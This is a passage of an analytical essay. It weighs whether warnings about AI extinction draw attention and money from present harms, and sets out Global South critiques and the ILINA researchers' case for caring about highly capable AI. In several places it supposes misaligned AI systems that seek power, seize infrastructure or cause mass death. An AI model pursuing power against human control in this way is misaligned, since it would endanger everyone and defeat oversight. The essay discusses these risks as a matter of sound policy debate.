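If talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms, people who hear it should worry less about biased or intrusive software than similar people who do not. Newspapers might also report less on such harms than they otherwise would. If it draws money away, we should find funders who cut or refused grants for work on present harms in order to pay for work on extinction. A large budget for existential risk would not prove this, because the donors might otherwise have spent the money on vaccines or kept it. If it affects regulation, we should find a bill or a summit where officials dropped or weakened an item on present harms to make room for extinction.

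One of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might worry about both extinction and present harms, even though a parliament has limited time to debate bills on them.

### The argument as its defenders make it

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain most clearly how the distraction would work. They published it in the magazine Noema in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that academics and funders also have to choose among problems. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can come to focus on one danger. Making extinction a "global priority" would therefore take effort away from surveillance, bias, privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

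Richards and colleagues also think that rules written for superintelligence could do damage. Limits on the open release of models might help keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues object to ranking existential risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they do not want research on it to stop.

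They claim that prioritising extinction may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, since a regulator who spends the year on credit scoring has less time for runaway AI agents. They answer that work on present problems, such as manipulation by AI systems, also makes extinction less likely. That is true of some work, but fairer training data would do little to correct a machine with the wrong goal.

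O'Sullivan, in the other Noema essay, focuses more on regulation. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest duties on the developers of very large models. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks, while workers supervised by algorithms still depend on increasingly inadequate laws. He considers the distraction deliberate, whereas Richards and colleagues think that most people who warn of extinction are sincere and have overlooked the consequences.

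The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that catastrophe "sells too well", because false answers and lost privacy look trivial beside the end of humanity. They say talk of catastrophe also steers investors towards supporting philosophers who study future threats.

The Global South version of the argument has the same structure but a different list of neglected harms. The first is surveillance, which Africa Is a Country counts as both a present harm and a future risk. The second is disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recalls the misinformation that spread in Kenya before large language models existed, and argues that similar disruption would matter far more in the Global South than elsewhere.

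The third harm on the list is precarious data work. Tech Policy Press' *How AI hype masks the exploitation of African workers* is based on a year of interviews with people in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya who train language models by correcting errors and shaping answers. Companies divide this work into small online tasks done by hundreds of thousands of people, mostly outside rich countries.

These harms are real, but evidence that the world neglects data workers does not show that talk of extinction is the reason. Buyers of AI in California might have ignored a worker in Nairobi even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

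### Ten thousand readers, two countries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in subject.

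Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment that belief rose by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

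One result did support critics such as Jecker and colleagues. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the results may differ because the two publics do, but chance is a simpler explanation.

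Participants also did not have to choose between dangers in the ratings, since they could give every one ten out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes or sign a petition, which comes closer to setting priorities, but they based their published conclusion on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

The study nevertheless has a reputation for settling the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A 2026 research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, more cautiously treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

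Of the study's 10,800 participants, 9,300 lived in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, so none lived in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Few Kenyans in Pew's survey had heard a lot about AI, so a headline about extinction might be one of the first things many of them read on the subject. It could make them curious about AI's other dangers or draw their attention away from them, and we can't tell which from this study.

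Later research is mixed on how strongly the warnings affect people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, the warnings are too weak to draw much attention away from other harms. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. An audience with a median estimate of 50% before the event is not typical of the public, and the reported results do not show whether concern about other harms fell.

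*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from 27 countries, including some in Africa, into six kinds of risk. Societal risks received the most coverage, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Each region broadly followed this pattern. Extinction therefore did not dominate the news, although a count of articles cannot show what editors would have printed in place of stories about extinction. The sample has no Latin American news, and it predates the wave of extinction stories in African media in September 2026.

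A similar study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), includes South Africa and India but relies mainly on articles in English. It could easily miss what people read in isiZulu or Hindi.

### A problem with the African version

African governments rarely mention the longer-term dangers of advanced AI, so talk of those dangers can hardly have pushed surveillance or data work out of their policies. If African ministries neglect data workers, the more likely causes are the ones discussed earlier, such as the wish to attract investment.

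The claim could still be true of institutions outside Africa whose decisions affect the continent. A foundation in New York might fund a study of misalignment instead of a digital rights group in Lagos, or diplomats might spend a summit discussing superintelligence instead of current harms. A test of the claim would therefore need to examine funders and international bodies.

### Where the money went

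*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a 2023 essay by an AI governance researcher, examines whether groups working on present harms lost funding after that spring's extinction warnings. The grants suggest that funding increased. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, after granting it $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a deadline.

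The essay admits that funders can take months or longer to respond to a change in mood, so these grants rule out only a sudden collapse. They also provide no evidence about African organisations, because the grants compared all went to US-based groups.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, gave 86% of its 2025 round to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Given that purpose, if AI drew money away from other causes, it probably drew it from work on other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, rather than from support for data workers.

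Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of the foundation's grants, includes $1,557,000 for the running costs of the research group Timaeus and $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. The fellowship fits O'Sullivan's complaint that donors worried about superintelligence help to place people near government, but it does not show that anyone working on present harms lost a grant.

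The closest thing to a diversion is much smaller. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records a grant of $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to reduce risks from AI. The money came from a budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance" that might otherwise have supported a group fighting surveillance. We can't call this displacement without also knowing which proposals Packard turned down.

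None of these figures gives a total for the field or shows how much money of either kind reaches Africa, so the claim about funding remains possible but unproven.

### Three roundtables out of four

On regulation, both sides cite the same executive order. *Attention on existential risk from AI* cites it as evidence against the distraction claim because the order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and because the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League called it "quite comprehensive". O'Sullivan argues that mentioning a harm is easier than imposing a duty. He is right, but he doesn't show that employers would have faced stricter duties if the order had ignored frontier models.

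California is a clearer case. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could hold back innovation and overlooked dangers from smaller systems. If talk of extinction had dominated the agenda there, we would expect the opposite result.

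Swoboda and colleagues also question what caused what. ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it, so the two could have risen together without the fear causing the investment. Technology executives had influence over policy long before they talked about extinction. The philosophers conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the pause, and the group takes much of its evidence from the 2023 essay, so the two are not independent.)

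The critics have better evidence from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise harms in these areas, and that existing international processes and national governments could deal with them better.

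That is a reasonable division of labour for a country with strong regulators. It works less well for most African countries, where the Global Index on Responsible AI found no concrete activity on AI safety. A Kenyan data worker whose client is in San Francisco also needs more than one government to act. But without the fear of extreme risks, Britain might never have called the summit, and there might have been no roundtables at all instead of three on catastrophe.

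According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe but called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. It said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

*A genealogy of AI safety* notes that the British and American safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. If concern about extinction had been crowding out work on bias or labour, a retreat from that concern should have left more room for that work. The new names alone do not show that the institutes changed their priorities, but comparing their work before and after 2025 would test the crowding-out claim better than most attempts so far.

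### Can governments do both?

In early 2024, Heather Ashby, a foreign policy specialist in Washington, argued in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should deal with both existential and near-term AI risks and should not use limited resources as an excuse to ignore either. A few countries might let AI influence the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and everyone else would share the consequences. Authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance, and automated risk checks could keep millions of people from getting bank accounts.

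She objects to the outsized role of the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the British summit, and wants the United Nations to bring in more countries. She also suggests developing recommendations on AI within the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly Global South states that Uganda had just begun to chair.

In reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly asks why we should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one way they could be connected, which is that the social and political harms of present systems could make other existential risks worse. For instance, people who no longer believe any broadcast would be harder to warn about a pandemic.

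The critics answer that budgets and negotiating time are limited, a point Richards and colleagues made in advance. This argument is most persuasive for small states. The United States can send separate teams to talks on frontier models and on labour standards, but a ministry with one technology envoy has to choose between them. Ashby's proposal would not give that envoy more time, but it might give the envoy's government more say over the meeting's agenda.

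The conflict is more serious for some policies than for others. Independent testing and incident reports could help with both biased software and runaway agents. Limits on releasing open models might slow the spread of a dangerous system but also prevent a Nigerian laboratory from adapting a good one to Yoruba.

Counting grants or roundtables cannot settle the whole disagreement, because calling something a distraction assumes that it matters less than what it displaces. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is right, governments should give the subject more time even if other work gets less. If Richards and colleagues are right that such an extinction is extremely unlikely, even a little time taken from other work is too much. *Attention on existential risk from AI* concludes that people should argue about the size of the risks instead. El Louadi (2025), at the University of Tunis, does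 so in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which examines each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment.

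## Whose catastrophe counts, and who gains from the warning?

Many critics who write about the Global South start by asking who faces AI's risks and who gets to describe them. They object to existential-risk narratives as imports from rich countries. They argue mainly that these narratives leave out ruin that strikes only some societies, add to the power of companies that take labour and materials from the South, assume a single path to progress, and grew out of a racist tradition.

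An objection of this kind can be that a catastrophe is less likely than the people warning about it claim, or it can be about who speaks for humanity and who decides what to do. An objection about authority can be right even if the danger is large. A government that confuses the two might ignore a real danger because it distrusts the people raising it, or accept an unfair remedy because it is frightened.

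### Ruin without superintelligence

The case for counting local ruin comes from Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. Whether a society survives an event depends on how vulnerable and exposed it is, as well as on the hazard itself.
2. Societies in the Global South are more vulnerable and more exposed than those in the North, partly because of their colonial past.
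3. AI already creates military, economic and environmental hazards for them.
4. So people in the Global South already face AI risks as grave as those in the usual existential-risk scenarios, without any superintelligence.

The first premise is right, because an earthquake that cracks plaster in a city with reinforced buildings can kill thousands in a city without them. Singh and Vale think that most discussion of existential risk concentrates on the hazard and on "one-hit knock-outs" such as asteroids. Part of their explanation comes from a researcher named Kuhlemann, who calls some risks "sexy" because they are easy to picture, belong to an obvious academic field, strike suddenly and involve technology. Toxic waste from old computers involves technology but lacks the other three features.

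The evidence for the third premise is weaker, because the deaths Singh and Vale point to are real but are little evidence about AI. They cite a United Nations panel's report that combatants in Libya had used weapons with "fire, forget and find" capabilities against retreating forces. They also count American and Israeli strikes in the Middle East and Africa, but they call those weapons only partially autonomous. One report they rely on is about drones, which people usually fly by remote control.

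Their main economic example is the call centre industry in countries such as the Philippines. According to a 2021 news report they quote, bots did almost 25% of the work, up from less than 10% before the pandemic. A worker who loses such a job may be unable to feed a family, and the state may have no benefits to offer. But the country would survive, and its economy could recover.

Singh and Vale therefore broaden the meaning of "existential" in two ways, applying it to losses that affect only part of humanity and to losses that people could later repair. It is reasonable to speak of an existential risk to a people, because colonial conquest permanently destroyed whole societies, and the survival of people elsewhere would have been no comfort to their members. But including repairable losses defeats the word's purpose, which was to distinguish losses from which nobody recovers.

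*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a South African article in a digital humanities journal, shows where this stretching can lead. It calls AI's replacement of human labour "a form of economic genocide" and proposes equitable access to technology and attention to ethics as remedies. Equitable access would make no sense as a remedy for genocide, so the word expresses how angry people are about unemployment but does not help anyone decide what to do about it.

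Singh and Vale make a better argument, using Bostrom's own categories. Bostrom counts "flawed realization" as an existential catastrophe, meaning a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale propose that it would probably qualify if humanity escaped a hostile superintelligence, or even built a friendly one, but caused ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South by doing so. It would if nobody could repair the damage afterwards, but they don't show that present inequality is permanent in this sense. A superintelligence controlled by a few people might make it permanent, which is close to the worry about global dictatorship in *The Elephant*.

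Their essay is best read as a correction to the study of causes, because it adds ways AI could ruin people without giving any reason to think the familiar way is less likely. Its first premise also limits it, since vulnerability matters greatly in a disaster that some people survive, such as a long failure of banks and power grids, but much less if a machine kills everyone.

### Who profits and who pays

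Critics of the 4IR call it a new form of empire, and several writers say the same of AI. Birhane (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that technology companies now colonize by controlling the digital systems people depend on, where governments once used force. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was using satellite images and computer vision to map the population of most of Africa. It presented the map as humanitarian aid and a way to connect people who were offline. Birhane objects that Facebook had made itself the authority on where Africans live, and that its claim to know what Africans needed reminded many of them of colonialism.

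She wants Africans to stop describing AI as a godlike power that learns independently of its makers, because people "create, control, and are responsible for" any system. She doesn't discuss extinction, but if she is right, a story about a machine escaping control may hide the responsibility of the company that built it.

Rachel Adams connects this kind of criticism to existential risk directly. Adams (2025), in *The new empire of AI*, identifies growing inequality as the biggest threat to what AI could achieve. According to EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), an account of the book's launch at the University of Cape Town, she also links talk of AI as a threat to humankind with the struggle between the United States and China to control the technology. (EthicsLab is a sympathetic witness, since Adams is one of its honorary research associates.)

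Put together, these writers support an argument that none of them states in full:

1. The companies and governments that build advanced AI gain authority by warning that it could end humanity.
2. They also depend on labour, minerals and data from the Global South, on terms that people there did not set.
3. Those who gain from a danger should not get to define it for those who bear the costs.
4. So people in the Global South should not let AI companies or the great powers decide for them which dangers come first.

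The first premise has some support. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that promote AGI and finds that they present the choices of particular firms and investors as a historical process that nobody chose. Critics of those firms then seem to be resisting history. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites OpenAI's claim that it wants AGI to amplify humanity while the company steers through "massive risks", which makes building the technology sound like a duty. But the same study quotes Andreessen, who dismisses such risks and calls deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder". A company can therefore claim moral authority whether it warns of the danger or denies it.

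The second premise has more support, much of it about labour. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes the "ghost workers" who label the data that AI systems learn from. Many of them live in former colonies, and some work where labour laws are weak. Mohamed and his co-authors acknowledge that the work brings income and flexible hours, but they say companies pay very little for it and give hardly any thought to working conditions. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, told TIME that talk of sentient machines is part of an effort to hide these workers. Like Hlophe, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that Adams founded, points to child miners in Congo. It concludes that Africans have always taken part in technology, but mostly through work that is tedious, badly paid and often harmful.

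The clearest African case in *Decolonial AI* is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that developed and tested its algorithmic tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. It planned to use them later in American and British elections. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Mohamed and colleagues call this ethics dumping, the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with fewer safeguards. They add that the company's interference worked against social cohesion, and ask why it drew international attention only when Western democracies were affected.

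Kenya's August 2017 election cannot have been a rehearsal for the American election in which Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump, because it took place nine months later. The dates fit Nigeria much better, and the Nigerian case is enough to show a company taking risks with Africans that it might not have taken at home. But it supports only the second premise, because Cambridge Analytica did not gain its influence by warning about extinction.

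Africans also have a stake in some of the companies that critics call colonial. Birhane says Safaricom, Kenya's mobile money company, enriches foreign shareholders while poor Kenyans stay in debt. By her figures, Vodafone controls 40% of it, but the Kenyan government owns 35% and so takes a large share of the profits. She also criticises Vumacam, a South African company whose cameras in Johannesburg flag "unusual behaviour" and most often pick out Black people, particularly manual workers. The Mail & Guardian's *The mirage of AI* (2025) similarly describes lenders in South Africa charging poor borrowers interest of 50% to 112%. Africans can exploit other Africans with AI, and Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest".

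None of this makes a catastrophe less likely, and neither did O'Sullivan's attack on the AI companies. The history also does not fit the idea that the warning is self-serving. Turing and Good imagined machines beyond human control decades before any AI company had something to sell. MIRI's global "off switch" would also be disastrous for the industry's profits.

It is much stronger as an argument about authority. Most countries already accept the third premise for medicines. A drug company knows more about its product than anyone else, but it does not decide whether the product is safe enough to sell. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's view of its own models is useful evidence, but OpenAI should not decide for Kenya how much risk is acceptable.

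Birhane says she rejects a business model, not AI itself. She wants guidelines that protect rights and privacy, and she wants African developers to build tools for local needs, such as a model by a Kenyan researcher and her team that diagnoses disease in cassava plants. A local cassava model could free farmers from a foreign supplier, but neither it nor the guidelines would give Kenya a say over a frontier laboratory.

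### One road to progress

The essay from the Global Center on AI Governance also objects to the race to AGI itself. It argues that after the Second World War, President Harry Truman described the varied societies of the Global South as "underdeveloped" and prescribed more production and more Western science. According to the essay, this created a myth that every country must follow one path to Western industrial modernity, and trying to follow it left Africans dependent on the West while resources continued to leave the continent. The essay sees AGI and superintelligence as a continuation of that path, and concludes that pursuing them without changing who does the work and who benefits will depend on exploiting Africans again.

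To support the historical claim, the Global Center cites a maxim of the cybernetician Stafford Beer, that the purpose of a system is what it does. If decades of development projects have produced dependence, then dependence is what they are for, whatever the donors intended. This is a useful warning against judging a policy by its brochure. But systems do many things, and a critic can choose the effects that suit the argument. The essay itself credits Africans with pioneering mobile money, which nobody could have read off Truman's plan. (Birhane uses a mobile money company as an example of extraction, so the critics disagree even about Africa's best-known digital success.)

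The best reply comes from Sally Matthews, a scholar the essay cites, who points out that criticism of development has to reckon with Africans who want materially comfortable lives. A family without electricity may not care whether its wish for a refrigerator repeats a Western story about modernity. Matthews suggests separating the idea of a dignified life from the industrialised West. The essay acknowledges this tension, but it doesn't say how anyone would choose between a Western technology that people want and a local alternative that does not yet exist.

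AGI is easier to criticize than refrigerators, because hardly anyone outside a few companies has asked for it. The essay draws on the journalist Karen Hao, who argues that intelligence has no agreed scientific definition, so companies can change the goal while they raise money to reach it. It also warns about the water and electricity that large models use and the carbon emissions they cause, but gives no figures.

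The Global Center questions whose intelligence superintelligent machines are supposed to exceed. In Zambia, it reports, people understand intelligence as social responsibility as well as mental ability, and similar ideas are common across sub-Saharan Africa. Large language models perform most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. A machine that only became more capable in the same way would be "paradoxically" unintelligent by a Zambian standard.

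The view that intelligence includes wisdom and care for others is closer to a restatement of the danger than a reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis already allows for a highly capable machine that has neither. A Zambian elder could fairly refuse to call such a machine intelligent, but it could still seize the power grid.

The essay barely mentions extinction. It rejects AGI as a goal, whereas the existential-risk narrative presents AGI as a danger, and a person could believe both. Someone who thinks AGI is a wasteful Western dream and someone who thinks it will kill everyone could sign the same petition against building it. They would disagree about urgency, because pursuing a wasteful goal does most of its harm slowly, while a misaligned machine might do its harm quickly.

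### Eugenics, longtermism and AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published the most sweeping of these attacks in 2024. They coined the name "TESCREAL" for a group of overlapping ideologies, and Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their case. The letters stand for transhumanism, the aim of improving human beings through technology; Extropianism, an early branch of it; singularitarianism, which looks forward to an intelligence explosion; Cosmism, whose modern followers hope to spread through space; Rationalism, a movement that studies how to reason better; effective altruism; and longtermism. The argument, much shortened, is:

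1. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human "stock" by controlling who had children, first developed transhumanism.
2. The other ideologies are closely connected to transhumanism, and many of their followers share the eugenicists' prejudices and their preoccupation with IQ.
3. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, which their followers imagine as either utopia or apocalypse.
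4. So the race to AGI carries on a eugenic project, and talk of making AGI "safe" helps its builders avoid responsibility for present harms.

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. Francis Galton founded the first in the nineteenth century, and it declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to alter people within one generation. Its supporters deny any link with the racism of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt them, citing statements by leading figures and support for Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and IQ. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the "humanity" these movements hope to save has never really included Black people.

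Longtermism matters most to the politics of existential risk. It is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, because far more people may live then than are alive now. Strong longtermism makes it the top priority. *Eigenism* (2026), a critical work of ethics, quotes the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, who wrote in 2019 that when we evaluate actions we can often "simply ignore all the effects contained in the first 100 (or even 1000) years". They would use nearer effects mainly to break ties.

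Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives on average (10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶), ten times as many as a vaccination programme certain to save 100,000 people this year. When so many future people are counted, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything a health ministry could do.

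The obvious reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in software. Those measurements are no less accurate because he developed the methods. Likewise, whether the orthogonality thesis is true does not depend on what its supporters believed about IQ.

Where an idea comes from may still affect how much weight to give to agreement among its supporters. If a hundred people from one social circle all put the chance of extinction at 10%, their estimates are not independent, because they have read the same books and listened to one another. Gebru and Torres give a reason to discount that kind of agreement, but not to reject an argument whose premises anyone can check.

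Their third premise also groups together people who want opposite things. The wealthy backers they name include Andreessen and Jaan Tallinn, who has paid for much of the research into AI's dangers. A page on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* recommends an article in which Torres calls the futures imagined by effective altruists and by accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, "more or less identical". That may be true if both groups hope for a galaxy full of happy digital minds, but in the next ten years one group would try to stop a laboratory that the other would try to speed up. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes more carefully that longtermism can support warnings about AI or justify the pursuit of AGI. Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

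The paper also makes an argument that does not depend on its claims about eugenics. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific use, but nobody can properly test an "undefined" system such as AGI for safety. A bridge designer knows the load a bridge must carry, but the makers of a machine that is supposed to do everything cannot list every situation in which it must behave well. Tests for particular dangers may show that the machine is unsafe, but passing them all would not show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build well-defined systems with limited purposes. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence through completely different reasoning.

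The argument about priorities holds even if we set the ancestry aside. A donor who counts a trillion possible people equally with those alive today will nearly always fund a research programme in California over a clinic in Malawi, and Malawians have no say in the method. Birhane makes a related complaint about AI ethics in general, which she says follows a utilitarian rule of doing the most good for the greatest number. Minorities lose under such a rule whenever their interests conflict with those of a larger group, and a trillion possible people would outnumber any group alive today.

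But people can take the extinction warnings seriously without being longtermists. About eight billion people are alive now. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is correct, the expected toll among them alone is over 800 million deaths, and even a 1% chance would mean 80 million. So a government that rejects longtermism still has to decide whether the estimates are any good, and the four objections do little to lower them.

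### Who gets to decide

*Decolonial AI* accepts a warning while objecting to the authority behind it. Two of its three authors worked at DeepMind, a company that was itself trying to build AGI. Mohamed and colleagues discuss the Asilomar principles, an early set of ethical guidelines from 2017 that focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They call both issues critical, but object that the principles were written without recognising that such risks reach conflict zones in developing countries first, or asking whose values were represented. They also cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented.

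More recent writers have also combined the two worries. In *If we don’t control the AI industry* (2025), published by the University of Queensland, the Australian academic Michael Noetel reviews Hao's book on the power of OpenAI alongside one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on extinction. Noetel warns that engineers "grow" modern AI systems more than they design them, so nobody fully understands how they work. If he is right, a country outside the industry has two reasons to want a say in it: a few companies are gaining power over everyone else, and they may not control the machines that give them that power.

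Not all of the critics write from the South. Singh and Vale wrote from universities in Edinburgh and Leiden, Birhane from Dublin, and Mohamed and his co-authors from London and Oxford. The Canadian and British governments funded the series that includes the Global Center's essay. It would be unfair to dismiss them for this, just as it is unfair to dismiss Bostrom because of his donors. But "imported" describes part of the criticism as well as the warnings. Mohamed and colleagues list "speaking for the oppressed" among the mistakes decolonial writers have to avoid.

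## Why do some Global South researchers say highly capable AI is their concern?

Warnings about very advanced AI have supporters in the Global South as well as critics. A small group of researchers, many of them African, argues that countries without a frontier AI laboratory have more to lose than most if the technology goes wrong, and that some of these countries could help prevent that. Much of this work comes from the ILINA Program, which researches the governance of AI safety. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so the group has close ties to the Western debate.

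In 2023 the group asked what such countries could do about an AI catastrophe, and in 2024 it asked why they should care. By 2026 it was asking how anyone would find out which AI systems are dangerous in Africa.

### Bystanders with supercomputers

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, complain that most research on preventing an AI catastrophe covers only the United States, China and Europe. They take the case that a catastrophe is likely from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and ask the reader to assume it is plausible. They also follow his definition of highly capable AI, which is close to superintelligence. Such a system outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans using a model of the world, and has "strategic awareness", roughly a grasp of what power would allow it to do.

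They argue first that training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so a country that hosts the machines can set conditions for their use. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Four were among the world's 500 fastest, with the best ranked 75th. The chip company Nvidia and India's Reliance Industries had also announced plans for a faster machine. Abungu, Malonza and Adan want governments to require anyone training a large model on a public supercomputer to report the work, and to pause training if the model shows dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would also have to report large training runs, and might have to verify their customers' identities.

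American companies might also train models in rented data centres abroad. The evidence at the time pointed the other way, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in Iowa. The three authors reply that training, unlike answering users' questions, does not have to happen near the customer, and that data protection laws may one day force companies to do some of it in countries such as India. Their evidence from Africa is thin. They point out that an Amazon data centre in South Africa is served by a 10-megawatt solar farm, and that one estimate put the minimum for training the best models of the day at 10 megawatts. Training frontier models now takes far more power. They also concede that American regulation would be the main control, leaving the host country with inspections, fines and cooperation with foreign regulators.

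Labour is another source of influence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, and the company uses those choices to adjust the model. OpenAI has hired Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data. Sama reportedly paid its labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and his co-authors propose a higher minimum wage for this work, psychological support and higher taxes on the contractors. They hope the extra cost would make highly capable AI harder to build.

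Data workers have a good claim to better pay in any case, but the proposal could make AI more dangerous. Human feedback is one of the main ways to make a model behave well, and a company facing higher prices might buy less of it, move the work elsewhere or use AI feedback instead. Abungu and colleagues admit that rich companies might simply pay the higher prices. They also suggest that lenders and donors could use loan and aid conditions to persuade governments to adopt the tax, but relying on this outside pressure weakens the case that the Global South has influence of its own.

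Open models raise a different problem, because the danger could come from the South. Once a company publishes a model, a team in India or Singapore can retrain it cheaply and perhaps make it less safe. One group built the chatbot Vicuna by retraining a Meta model on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna scored 92% of ChatGPT's quality in a test graded using GPT-4. Stricter tests found that models trained this way mostly copy the better model's style without matching its knowledge. A later model, Orca, narrowed the gap by training on the larger model's explanations as well as its answers.

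Finally, these countries help to write international rules. What poorer countries said about their interests mattered in negotiations on climate change and on patents for medicines. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if such countries came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. A minister who has learned from talk of the 4IR that countries late to adopt new technology stay poor could easily believe this. The 4IR language that brought superintelligence into South African debate might then make limits on superintelligence harder to negotiate.

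Most of the 2023 evidence about computing and talent concerns India and Singapore, and a year later Abungu's next paper excluded Singapore from the Global South. Malawi or Bolivia would have few of these ways to exert influence, except in negotiations.

### Six reasons to care

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They lowered the bar for "highly capable". It now meant AI that performs economically valuable tasks at least as well as people do, which they expected within five to ten years. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. They describe six dangers:

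- Rich countries automate the work they now send abroad, and poorer economies lose their main advantage, which is cheap labour.
- Wars become more frequent and more deadly.
- Repressive governments become harder to remove.
- AI systems manipulate people who trust technology and have had less schooling.
- Western culture dominates other cultures even more than it does now.
- A misaligned system causes mass death, possibly human extinction.

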